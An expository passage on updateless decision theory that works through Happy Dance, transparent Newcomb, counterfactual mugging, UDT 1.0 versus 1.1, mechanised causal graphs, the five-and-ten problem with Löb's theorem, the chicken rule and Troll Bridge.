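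One might look for a better measure of distance, one that keeps the probability of money fixed in Happy Dance but lets the probability of a full box change in transparent Newcomb. *The Happy Dance Problem* argues that the prior doesn't contain enough information for this. Two stories that lead to exactly the same prior can make this concrete:

- A fair coin decides whether the agent gets the money. The agent is 80% confident that it would dance, and this has nothing to do with the coin.
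- Omega decides, and gives the money to 80% of the agents that would dance and 20% of those that wouldn't. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be of either kind.

In both stories, the probability is 0.4 for money with a dance, 0.1 for money without one, and 0.5 for no money. But the agent should plan not to dance in the story with the coin and to dance in the story with Omega.

| | Dancing | Not dancing |
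|---|---|---|
| Value of the policy if the coin decides | $450 | $500 |
| Value of the policy if Omega decides | $720 | $200 |
| Material conditional, in both stories | $400 | $166.67 |
| Adams conditioning, in both stories | $450 | $500 |

Conditioning on the material conditional gives the right advice about Omega but the wrong advice about the coin, and Adams conditioning does the opposite. Any other method that uses only these three probabilities and the utilities must also give the same advice in both stories, so it is wrong in one of them. Similarly, solutions in the literature on Judy Benjamin needed something beyond the probabilities: weights, background propositions or the habits of headquarters.

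### Conditioning every copy of the agent at once

Garrabrant suggests a way to keep Adams conditioning and still take one box. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, there are two instances, one in front of the boxes and one inside Omega. When the agent supposes that it takes a certain act given a certain observation, it should suppose this of both instances. Each instance still can't affect its own observation, but the copy can affect what the real agent sees.

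Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. If both instances take one box on seeing two full boxes, the real agent finds the large box full 99% of the time. If both instances take both boxes, it finds the large box full only 1% of the time. This gives one-boxing and two-boxing their correct values, $991 and $110. The method also works in counterfactual mugging if Omega consults a copy when the coin lands heads. Supposing that the copy pays adds $5,000, so the value of paying rises from -$50 to $4,950.

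This requires the agent to know in advance where all its copies are, which Garrabrant finds unsatisfying. Omega might predict the agent without running a copy, either by analysing its code and proving what it will do or by running a different program that always gives the same answer. The agent would then have to decide which parts of Omega's reasoning count as instances of itself, and the probabilities in its prior don't settle that. It takes both boxes if it counts too few, and it might refuse to smoke if it counts something merely correlated with its choice, such as a gene.

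Using a causal graph doesn't remove this problem. A commenter on Demski's post proposed modeling Happy Dance as a causal graph with an arrow from the money to the agent, and representing a policy by changing how the agent responds to the money. Demski replied that this gives the same result as Garrabrant's proposal in this case, and that an agent using it would also take both boxes in transparent Newcomb. The commenter's agent could take one box if it treated the part of the graph inside Omega as something it controls. Demski agreed that this would work, but only after a "magical" step that finds the parts of the world the agent controls.

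### Would an updateless agent expect to dance?

Another commenter objected to the example, asking why an updateless agent's prior would give an 80% probability to doing the happy dance if the money comes, when such an agent presumably never does the dance. Demski had earlier made the same kind of objection to the smoking problem, arguing that an agent should know how it chooses. Demski admitted that the issue was serious and considered four defences, arguing against most of them.

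The easiest defence is that the earlier argument was about agents that learn. An agent that keeps updating has little excuse for being badly wrong about its own behaviour, but an updateless agent works from a fixed prior, which isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Demski wasn't satisfied with this defence. Being wrong about oneself seems an especially bad way to fail, and one could try to build the prior to prevent this. One possible tool is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

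Demski then pointed out that an accurate prior doesn't make the material conditional safe. If the agent is certain that it will dance, "if money, no dance" is true only in worlds without money. Not dancing is then worth $0 and dancing is worth $450, so the agent dances. If it is certain that it won't dance, not dancing is worth $500 and dancing is worth $0, so it doesn't dance. Both expectations are fixed points, meaning that each leads to the act that makes it accurate. An obvious response is to choose the better one, and then the agent never dances.

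Demski's third defence is that this response gives up the original project. To compare the two fixed points, the agent has to ask how things would go if its prior were different, and it can't work this out from a single prior. It also isn't clear that choosing among fixed points works in general. It gives the agent some influence over a predictor that consults the same reflective oracle, but a predictor might simulate the oracle without consulting it. The agent could then draw the wrong conclusion about what its choice affects. Demski also considered the more radical view that agents shouldn't have probabilities for their own acts, and that deciding just is constructing the fixed point. On that view, the argument about Happy Dance goes wrong at its first step, and changing how the agent conditions isn't enough.

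In the end, Demski kept the example as a warning about how not to define updateless decision theory. That seems right, because two stories can share a prior even when the agent isn't mistaken about itself. Suppose the agent is certain it will dance and has an 80% probability of getting the money. In one story, the money depends on a weighted coin, and not dancing would be worth $800 instead of $720. In the other, Omega decides as before, and not dancing would be worth $200. The prior is again the same in both stories, but it now assigns zero probability to getting money without dancing, so it contains even less information about what would happen if the agent didn't dance.

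Demski proposes fixing this by adding observation counterfactuals to the prior. The two stories would then have different priors, since the agent's disposition to dance would be independent of the money in one story and correlated with it in the other. But Demski grants that it isn't clear where the agent's beliefs about this correlation would come from.

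## Treating the agent as a function from observations to acts

Demski's observation counterfactuals are facts about the agent's code. "If the agent saw money, it would dance" describes what the code does when it receives a certain input. The statement is true or false in every possible case, including those where the agent never sees money, so the agent can condition on it like any other event.

### Adding dispositions to the prior

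A deterministic program gives one output for each input, so an agent either would dance on seeing money or wouldn't. Unlike the two material conditionals, these two possibilities can't both be true. *The Happy Dance Problem* adds one rule linking dispositions to behaviour: if the agent would dance on seeing money, and it does see money, then it dances. The prior can otherwise relate the disposition to the money in any way.

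The two stories about the dance, one in which a coin decides who gets the money and one in which Omega does, are built to have the same visible probabilities. They differ once the prior includes the agent's disposition.

| Case | Worth | Prior if the coin decides | Prior if Omega decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| would dance, money comes | $900 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| would dance, no money | $0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
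| wouldn't dance, money comes | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| wouldn't dance, no money | $0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The agent now supposes that it has the policy of dancing by conditioning on the first two rows, and the policy of not dancing by conditioning on the last two. This gives each policy its correct value in both stories. If the coin decides, dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500. If Omega decides, dancing is worth $720 and not dancing is worth $200.

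The original prior was missing only one number, the probability *x* that no money comes to an agent that would have danced. It can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the visible probabilities determine everything else. Dancing is worth 360/(0.4 + *x*) dollars and not dancing is worth 100/(0.6 − *x*) dollars, so the agent should dance if *x* is below about 0.38. Since *x* is 0.4 with the coin and 0.1 with Omega, the agent should dance only with Omega.

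The earlier methods also make assumptions about *x*. Adams conditioning amounts to setting *x* at 0.4, which assumes that the disposition has nothing to do with the money. Conditioning on the material conditional uses two values of *x*, 0.5 to evaluate dancing and 0 to evaluate not dancing. It therefore treats all the agents without money as dancers in one calculation and as non-dancers in the other, which gives each policy its lowest possible value.

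In some problems, an agent's disposition is correlated with one thing and independent of another. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series about making updateless decision theory computable, describes one called XOR blackmail. The agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000. Omega sends a letter asking for $100 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. An agent that follows EDT pays once it has the letter, because paying is then evidence that the house has no termites.

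The agent's disposition doesn't affect whether it has termites, but it does affect whether the letter comes. An agent that would pay receives the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, so it loses an average of $99 to Omega and $100 to termites. An agent that would refuse receives the letter only when it has termites, and loses only the average of $100 to termites. Conditioning on the disposition gives these expected losses of $199 and $100, so an updateless agent refuses. It pays in counterfactual mugging for a similar reason. Its disposition doesn't affect the coin, but does affect what Omega gives it on heads.

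These counterfactuals run in an unusual direction. Causal decision theorists ask what would have followed from an act that the agent didn't perform, whereas here the question is how the agent would have acted on an observation it didn't make. (Demski and Garrabrant later use "observation counterfactual" more broadly, for imagining what the world would be like if one had observed something else. Alice does this when she has a low card and thinks about what Bob would infer if she had a high one.)

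### Supposing one output or a whole policy

Happy Dance involves only one choice. An agent that has to respond to several possible observations could suppose a single observation counterfactual, as in the first version of Dai's theory, now called UDT 1.0, or a complete set of them, as in UDT 1.1.

McAllister gives exact definitions of both. On receiving an input X, UDT 1.0 evaluates each output Y by

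EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that things go as E describes if the algorithm returns Y on input X. UDT 1.1 replaces M(X, Y, E) with M(*f*, E), where *f* is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. It can find the best mapping before it receives any input, and then it only has to look up the answer.

Dai at first expected the two procedures to agree. According to Dai's account, quoted in a comment under *UDT1.01*, the best overall strategy was supposed to emerge from separate choices because the agent would take account of the logical correlations between its instances. Dai then found an apparent counterexample. Two copies of the agent, numbered 1 and 2, each see their number and answer A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they are the same.

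Suppose each copy has a credence of *q* that the other will answer A, and doesn't treat its own answer as evidence about the other's. Each copy then expects the two of them to get a total of 20 × (1 − *q*) dollars if it answers A and 20*q* dollars if it answers B. If *q* is below one half, both copies answer A, and if it is above one half, both answer B, so they get nothing either way. If *q* is one half, they are indifferent, and a shared rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, again leads them to give the same answer. Treating the answers as correlated doesn't help, because a copy that is certain the other will answer as it does expects nothing from either answer.

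UDT 1.1 compares four policies. Answering A as copy 1 and B as copy 2 is worth $20, as is the reverse, and the other two policies are worth nothing. The copies still have to break the tie between the two best policies, but now a shared rule makes both pick the same one, so they give different answers.

UDT 1.0 can succeed here with a suitable M. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will answer B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will answer A, each chooses well and both predictions turn out to be right. But they would also be right if both were reversed, and the two copies need matching predictions, so supplying those predictions already means choosing the policy.

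An example from LessWrong removes the tie. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation shows that the agent would have answered differently had the coin landed the other way. If the agent's credence that its simulated counterpart says "$20" is *q*, and its own answer is no evidence about this, then asking for $20 is worth 20*q* dollars and asking for $10 is worth 10 × (1 − *q*). UDT 1.0 therefore asks for $10 whenever *q* is below one third. Its counterpart does the same, so each was right to expect the other to say "$10". UDT 1.1 always asks for $20.

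*UDT1.01* compares this to a game in which every situation the agent might be in has its own player and all the players want the same thing. The players can still get stuck at a set of moves where none of them would gain by changing its move alone, although they would all gain by changing together. Choosing a whole policy avoids this but takes an enormous amount of computation. With two possible observations and two acts at each step, an agent has about two billion policies in a five-step problem and about 10^308 in a ten-step one.

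### Graphs with a node for the decision rule

Both versions still need M, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows one way to represent it. In the paper, each variable in an ordinary causal graph gets a second node for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is the agent's decision rule, a function from its observations to its acts.

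The two stories about dancing have different graphs. Both have an arrow from the money to the dance, because the agent sees the money before it dances, and another from the decision rule to the dance. The graph also has an arrow from the rule to the money if Omega decides, but not if the coin does.

The same node helps make problems with predictors well defined. Suppose a predictor fills the large box in transparent Newcomb if it expects the agent to take only that box. An agent that takes both boxes when the large box is full, and only the large box when it is empty, will always prove the predictor wrong. The graph also contains a loop if the prediction depends on the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before deciding. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the rule. The predictor can then respond to what the agent would do if the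 agent saw a full box, whatever the agent actually sees.

The graph also makes it easier to compare decision theories. An agent can condition on its decision or its rule, which gives it evidence about that variable's causes, or intervene on either one, which sets its value from outside and changes only its effects. MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish between physical and logical graphs, using a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against a twin, a program with the same source code. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Changing the agent's rule leaves the twin's rule alone in a physical graph, but in a logical graph it changes what the shared code does everywhere, including in the twin. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, uses the logical graph.

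| Theory | How it supposes | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on the act and the observation | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | as CDT, in a logical graph | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | conditions on the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
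| Updateless CDT | intervenes on the rule | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | intervenes on the rule, in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent problem, a theory's recommendation depends on whether it is updateless, and all three updateless theories recommend taking one box. They evaluate the rule instead of the act, and they stop conditioning on what the agent sees. The first change isn't enough by itself, because if an agent compares rules but still conditions on seeing the large box full, the prediction is already settled, and the rule of taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead with the usual prizes.

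(The classification simplifies FDT slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose an output for its current observation, as UDT 1.0 does, and MacDermott and colleagues treat it as choosing the whole rule.)

Updateless EDT and updateless CDT can still disagree, and a third story about the dance shows why. Half of all agents come from boisterous families and would dance if they got money, and 80% of them get it. The other half come from reserved families and wouldn't dance, and 20% of them get money. Nobody predicts anything, and the dance has no effect on the money.

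The prior is now the same as in the story with Omega, even with dispositions included. Updateless EDT conditions on the rule, so it again values dancing at $720 and not dancing at $200. Updateless CDT sets the rule without changing the agent's family, so the money comes half the time under either rule. It therefore values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500.

This is the smoking problem with a policy in place of an act. Adding observation counterfactuals to the prior therefore doesn't settle whether a correlation with the agent's disposition should count in favour of a policy. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only on problems like the smoking case, and philosophers question whether such problems are well defined. The tickle defence, the usual evidentialist reply to the smoking case, is harder to use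 here because it relies on the agent first taking account of its own urges, and an updateless agent doesn't update on them.

### An agent with a model of its predictor

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates policies in this way and ran it on Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that can't put a probability on everything. Such an agent can consider a set of hypotheses without saying how likely each one is, and it judges a policy by its worst expected result among them.

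In their version of the problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent may randomise, so its policy is a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The policy is therefore worth

10 × (*p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + (1 − *p*)

dollars. If α is 0.9, always taking one box is worth $9 and always taking both is worth $2. Raising *p* changes the value at a rate of 20α − 11, so one-boxing is better when the accuracy is above 0.55 and two-boxing is better when it is below.

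The agent calculates the value of each candidate policy and picks the best. Aryal and colleagues averaged its results over 1,000 episodes and found that it consistently chose the optimal policy at the accuracies they tested. They add that it takes one box for the correct reason, unlike an EDT agent, which they think misrepresents the problem's causal structure.

The experiment is less informative about where the agent's "if" comes from. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and the formula for the prediction, and Aryal and colleagues say that the agent has nothing to learn in this setting. It doesn't need worst-case reasoning either, because it has only one hypothesis to consider. Any agent that maximised the same formula would make the same choices.

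The infra-Bayesian rule for handling observations is relevant to updateless choice. When an ordinary Bayesian agent learns that an event didn't happen, it drops the branch where the event happened from its calculations. An infra-Bayesian agent also stops treating that branch as possible, but it adds the branch's expected value to a running total, called the offset, and keeps that total in later calculations.

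In counterfactual mugging, for example, suppose the agent has seen the coin land tails. The tails branch keeps its prior weight of one half, so paying contributes −$50. The heads branch goes into the offset, at $5,000 if the agent's policy is to pay and $0 if it is to refuse. Before a final rescaling, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays even though it has taken the result of the toss into account. But the value of the heads branch differs between policies only because the agent's model already makes Omega's payment depend on the policy, and with a fixed offset, paying would lose $50.

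### Does this explain the conditional or assume it?

All of these models start from what happens under each policy. Observation counterfactuals therefore come close to adding a policy variable to the prior, an approach Demski had rejected. In a later comment under *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski concedes that the theory becomes simple and well defined only if one assumes a basic policy object with known probabilistic relationships to everything else. That assumption supplies all the counterfactuals the agent needs but does not explain where they come from.

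*UDT1.01* raises a similar objection to UDT 1.1. In the general form of UDT 1.1, the environment is a function that takes the agent's whole policy and its observations so far, and returns probabilities for the next observation. Specifying this function takes a vast amount of information, and the usual decision problems include it from the start, with no explanation of how anyone could have got it. An updateless agent therefore relies on knowing in advance how the world responds to every policy it could have, even though it doesn't update on its observations.

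Observation counterfactuals still narrow the problem. In Happy Dance, the rule that dispositions determine behaviour leaves only one number, *x*, unknown. Someone outside the problem could measure it by running the code of many agents on the input "money" and recording how often the dancers and the others actually get paid.

MacDermott and colleagues describe the evidence each theory needs. For updateless EDT, one can observe how similar agents with different decision rules fare. For updateless CDT, one would assign the rules at random, which would break the link between disposition and family in the third story. They don't know of any suitable experiment for FDT, even in principle, because nobody can make a piece of code compile differently everywhere at once. They conclude that FDT needs a formal theory of logical causality.

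An agent in the middle of a decision can't observe how the world depends on its policy, because it only ever has one policy. An outside experimenter can try out different agents in a problem, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the experimenter has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty.

An agent could try to learn from repeated experience which conditionals are true, but no method of learning works in every possible environment. *UDT1.01* notes that for any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others, even those that differ only in a situation that never arises. An agent can't find the right policy in such an environment without trying them all. The post concludes that progress requires restricting the environments to a class with more structure. That seems reasonable, but the restriction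 is itself an assumption about which conditionals are true.

### Is there a fact about what the agent would have done?

Observation counterfactuals also raise a question about what kinds of facts exist. Demski and Jessica Taylor, another writer on decision theory, debated it in connection with a view that Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are only the acts an agent performs and the observations it makes, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While the agent is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can treat each act as possible and use material conditionals to work out what follows.

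Demski objected that Happy Dance makes material conditionals a poor choice for this purpose. The agent could instead condition on "A(*obs*) = *act*", where A is the agent treated as a function, but Demski argued that this gives up nonrealism. Using this condition means accepting that there is a fact about what the agent would do on observations it doesn't make.

Taylor replied that conditioning on "A(*obs*) = *act*" is still conditioning. It resembles the conditional "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" rather than "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have".

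Demski then proposed, as a test, that a real counterfactual is one that can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging has seen the coin land heads and is waiting to find out whether Omega will pay. A realist thinks there is a fact about what the agent would have done on tails, and that Omega can get it right or wrong. A nonrealist thinks there is only a fact about how Omega calculates its answer, and that no way of calculating it is the correct one.

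By this test, the material conditional "if tails, the agent pays" doesn't need realism, because it is true once the coin lands heads. The conditional probability of paying given tails doesn't need it either, because it is undefined once tails has probability zero. But "A(tails) = pay" can still be true or false after the coin lands heads, so Demski counts it as realist.

Taylor answered that if the observation is a sensory input, "A(*obs*) = *act*" is a fact of logic. A program has a definite output for each input, and one can work it out without supposing anything false. Taylor wanted to avoid logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a program gives an output it doesn't give, but wasn't trying to avoid causal facts about the machines that run programs. Demski accepted the clarification.

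Taylor and Demski disagreed less than they first seemed to. Taylor is right that we can ask without contradiction what a program does on an input it never receives. But an agent is also a physical object, and something has to make it true that this object runs one program and not another. A calculator that has only ever added 2 and 2 counts as an adding machine partly because of what it would display if someone pressed other keys. Demski's realism therefore seems hard to avoid, though it is a modest kind that most people already accept about calculators.

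Taylor also suggested that in Happy Dance the agent should update on the money before it considers dancing. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem. Once the agent has seen the money, conditioning on "if money, dance" is the same as conditioning on dancing. But an agent that updates on the money is no longer updateless.

An observation counterfactual about an input that never arrives is also harmless because the agent doesn't have to act on that input. But the agent has to suppose different answers to the input it does receive, and its program gives only one of them. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as supposing a mathematical falsehood, when the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true or false, since some possible agents do choose A. Supposing it is much like supposing that one is a dancer, and it works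 as long as the agent leaves open what kind of agent it is. But an agent that knows its own code may be able to work this out before it has finished deciding.

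## When the agent can prove what it will do

If an agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code, then which act it outputs on a given input is a question of mathematics, like whether 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336. To compare its options, the agent has to suppose that it takes each one, including those that contradict its code. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. So if the agent can prove that it won't take some act, it can also prove that taking the act would make it rich, or that doing so would ruin it.

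An ideal reasoner that knows its own code already knows what it will do, just as it already knows Omega's digit of pi, so it can't finish deciding before it finds out the answer. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up this idealisation doesn't remove the problem, because an agent with limited knowledge of logic can still come across a proof about itself.

### Choosing by proof

The simplest way to put "if my program outputs this" into an algorithm is to look for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version of UDT that does so. The agent A and its environment E are both programs. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about what programs output. Given a list of possible outcomes, from best to worst, and a list of policies, the procedure is:

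1. Start with the best outcome.
2. For each policy in turn, check whether PA proves "if A outputs this policy, E produces this outcome". Return the first policy that passes.
3. If no policy passes, move on to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

The "if" in step 2 is a material conditional. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a search for a proof will ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein offer the procedure as a definition of the best policy.

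In one example, a researcher has a copy of the agent's code and a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. The procedure first looks for a policy that loses nothing. If the agent refuses to pay, the researcher predicts this from the code and never releases the virus. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that refusing loses nothing, and the agent refuses. An agent that uses causal decision theory and has already seen the virus pays, because paying then costs less than refusing.

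Unlike Garrabrant's suggestion of conditioning every copy at once, this procedure doesn't require the agent to know where its copies are. The researcher's reasoning is part of E, so a proof about E has to account for it, whether the researcher runs the agent's own code or a different program that provably gives the same output.

Good proofs don't guarantee good results, however. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9. The agent works out that its best reply is 1, so it gets $1 and the person gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

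### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". It takes $5 if it finds a proof where *x* is greater than *y*, and $10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it takes $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

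Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent then finds the proof and takes $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning itself, since the two programs are short. Step 4 gives only a conditional, but that is enough for PA to prove P. By Löb's theorem (1955), for any statement P, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the smaller bill.

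The theorem relies on self-reference. Given a statement P that meets the condition, one can construct a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then PA also proves "if PA proves S, then P".
2. PA can check its own proof of S, so it proves "PA proves S" too. Putting these together, it proves P.
3. By the condition on P, if PA proves P, then P is true. So if PA proves S, then P.
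4. The last sentence of step 3 is equivalent to S, and PA can follow the argument up to there, so PA proves S. By step 2, it also proves P.

To trust its own proofs, PA would have to prove "if PA proves P, then P" for every P. Löb's theorem implies that it can do so only for statements that it proves anyway. If P is "0 = 1", for instance, the conditional is equivalent to PA's consistency, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Self-supporting proofs aren't always harmful. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. The theorem implies that both find such a proof and cooperate.

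In the five-and-ten problem, the agent proves that if it takes $10, it gets nothing. This is true as a material conditional because the agent doesn't take $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Further thought won't correct it, because the agent has made no logical error. The mistake, as in Happy Dance, was to let a material conditional guide the choice.

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure takes the $10, because it first looks for a proof that some act yields the best outcome. If PA proved that taking $5 yields $10, the agent would take $5 and get $5, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, the first proof the agent finds is that taking $10 yields $10. More generally, a proof that the agent won't take some act would make that act appear to have the best outcome. The agent would then take it, unless it had already found another act with the same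 outcome.

This protects the agent only when it applies the procedure to itself. Suppose it has to say what would be best for another program, one that always outputs "Low", where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that this program doesn't output Medium, and therefore that if it outputs Medium, the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may then recommend Medium. There may be no good answer to what such a program should have done, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, but the agent uses the same conditional to evaluate its own actions, and it works there only because the agent can't prove what it won't do.

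Another design searches for proofs, starting with short ones, and uses the first it finds to compare the two acts. It takes $10 in the simple case, where the honest proof is very short. Demski and Garrabrant point out that replacing the environment with a more complicated program that provably gives the same results makes the honest proof longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, so the agent finds it first and takes $5.

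### Acts with a probability of zero

An agent that uses conditional probabilities instead of proofs also can't evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. If it is certain that it will take $5, then the probability of any outcome given that it takes $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that it excludes any act the agent gives zero probability. An agent that is certain what it will do therefore does it. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes one box or both, depending on which it was certain it would do. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that extreme priors can make such an agent do anything.

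If the agent has a little doubt about what it will do, the conditional probabilities are defined, but they may still be useless. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a cosmic ray, as do Soares and Fallenstein. Suppose the agent believes it would take $10 rather than $5 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that repairing the damage would cost $1,000. Conditional on taking the $10, it expects to end up $990 worse off. It therefore takes the $5, which confirms its belief that only a damaged agent would do otherwise. The agent needed to know what taking the $10 would lead to, but the conditional probability reflects how it would have come to take the $10.

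### Making every act possible

One remedy, the chicken rule, has the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, this blocks the step from "PA proves P" to "the agent takes $5", because the agent would take $10 if it had proved that it wouldn't take $10. PA could rule out such a proof only by proving its own consistency, which it can't do, so the argument never reaches the point where Löb's theorem applies. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent never has to apply the rule. In a probabilistic version, the agent takes any action to which it assigns a probability of zero.

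An agent can deal with the cosmic ray, which the chicken rule doesn't address, by exploring. This means taking a random act on a small fraction of occasions. If the agent meets similar problems often enough, it learns from experience that taking the $10 gets it $10. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

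Exploration can also be dangerous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an exploring agent would eventually press it, and suggests experimenting only when the information is worth the risk. A different objection applies even to harmless acts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores and the interviewer can read the applicant's code. Stealing may benefit the applicant when it is a random experiment, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may dismiss it as a one-off, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

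This matters for an updateless agent because predictors respond to policies. Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb considers only what the agent does when it isn't exploring. An agent that normally takes one box finds $1,000 in the large box and $100 in the small one. If it takes both as an experiment, it gets $1,100. It concludes that two-boxing pays better, but if it normally took both boxes, it would find the large box empty and get only $100.

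One could also question whether the ratio formula defines conditional probability. Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) argues that it doesn't, because people had the concept before anyone wrote down the formula, and the formula fails in clear cases. Suppose a coin landed heads at noon. At 12:01 the chance that it landed tails is zero. The chance that it landed tails given that it landed tails should surely be 1, but the formula gives 0/0. Similarly, a point chosen at random on a perfectly spherical Earth has probability zero of lying on the equator, but given that it does, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is one half.

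Hájek proposes to treat conditional probability as basic and to keep the ratio as a constraint wherever it exists. An agent certain that it will take $5 could then still be certain that it gets $10 given that it takes $10, but the proposal so far also allows it to be certain that it gets nothing. In Hájek's examples, symmetry or logic settles the answer. Taking limits doesn't, because the result depends on which limit one takes. If one approaches the equator through narrower and narrower strips that are always wider in the west, the probability that a point on the equator is in the west comes out above one half. Similarly, the value of taking $10 stays at $10 as the chance of random exploration shrinks to zero, but at −$990 if it is the chance of a cosmic ray that shrinks.

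An event can also have a probability of zero without being impossible. The coin could have landed tails. But if the agent's program outputs "$5", then "the program outputs '$10'" is a contradiction and implies its own negation. If we condition on that statement, it should have a probability of 1, and by logic so should its negation. Hájek avoids this problem by considering only conditions that could be true. An agent that reasons about its own code would have to give up some of the logic as well.

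### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that several of these remedies fail. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. Hardly anyone thinks PA is inconsistent, so crossing should be safe. The agent looks for proofs about what each act leads to and takes the act with the highest utility it can prove. Such agents usually do well in the five-and-ten problem.

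Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument works inside PA:

1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that staying is worth 0. It would therefore cross only if it had also proved that crossing is worth 0 or 10.
3. PA then proves two different values for crossing. Since the agent does cross, PA can prove that too, and so it proves that −10 equals some other number. PA is therefore inconsistent.
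4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

The agent finds the proof and doesn't cross. That decision is understandable, because an agent that relies on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Its reasoning is stranger, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure.

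The problem becomes more serious when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose it assigns probability zero to anything it can disprove, uses the chicken rule, and otherwise does whatever has the highest conditional expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, its expected utility for crossing would be −10, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. The statement that crossing leads to −10 is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is again provable.

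This agent should be able to weigh the risk. If it assigned a probability of 0.001 to the chicken rule being its reason for crossing, the expected utility of crossing would be 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−10) = 9.98. Yet it refuses to cross even if an explosion would lower its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. If it drops the chicken rule, it is exposed to spurious proofs again.

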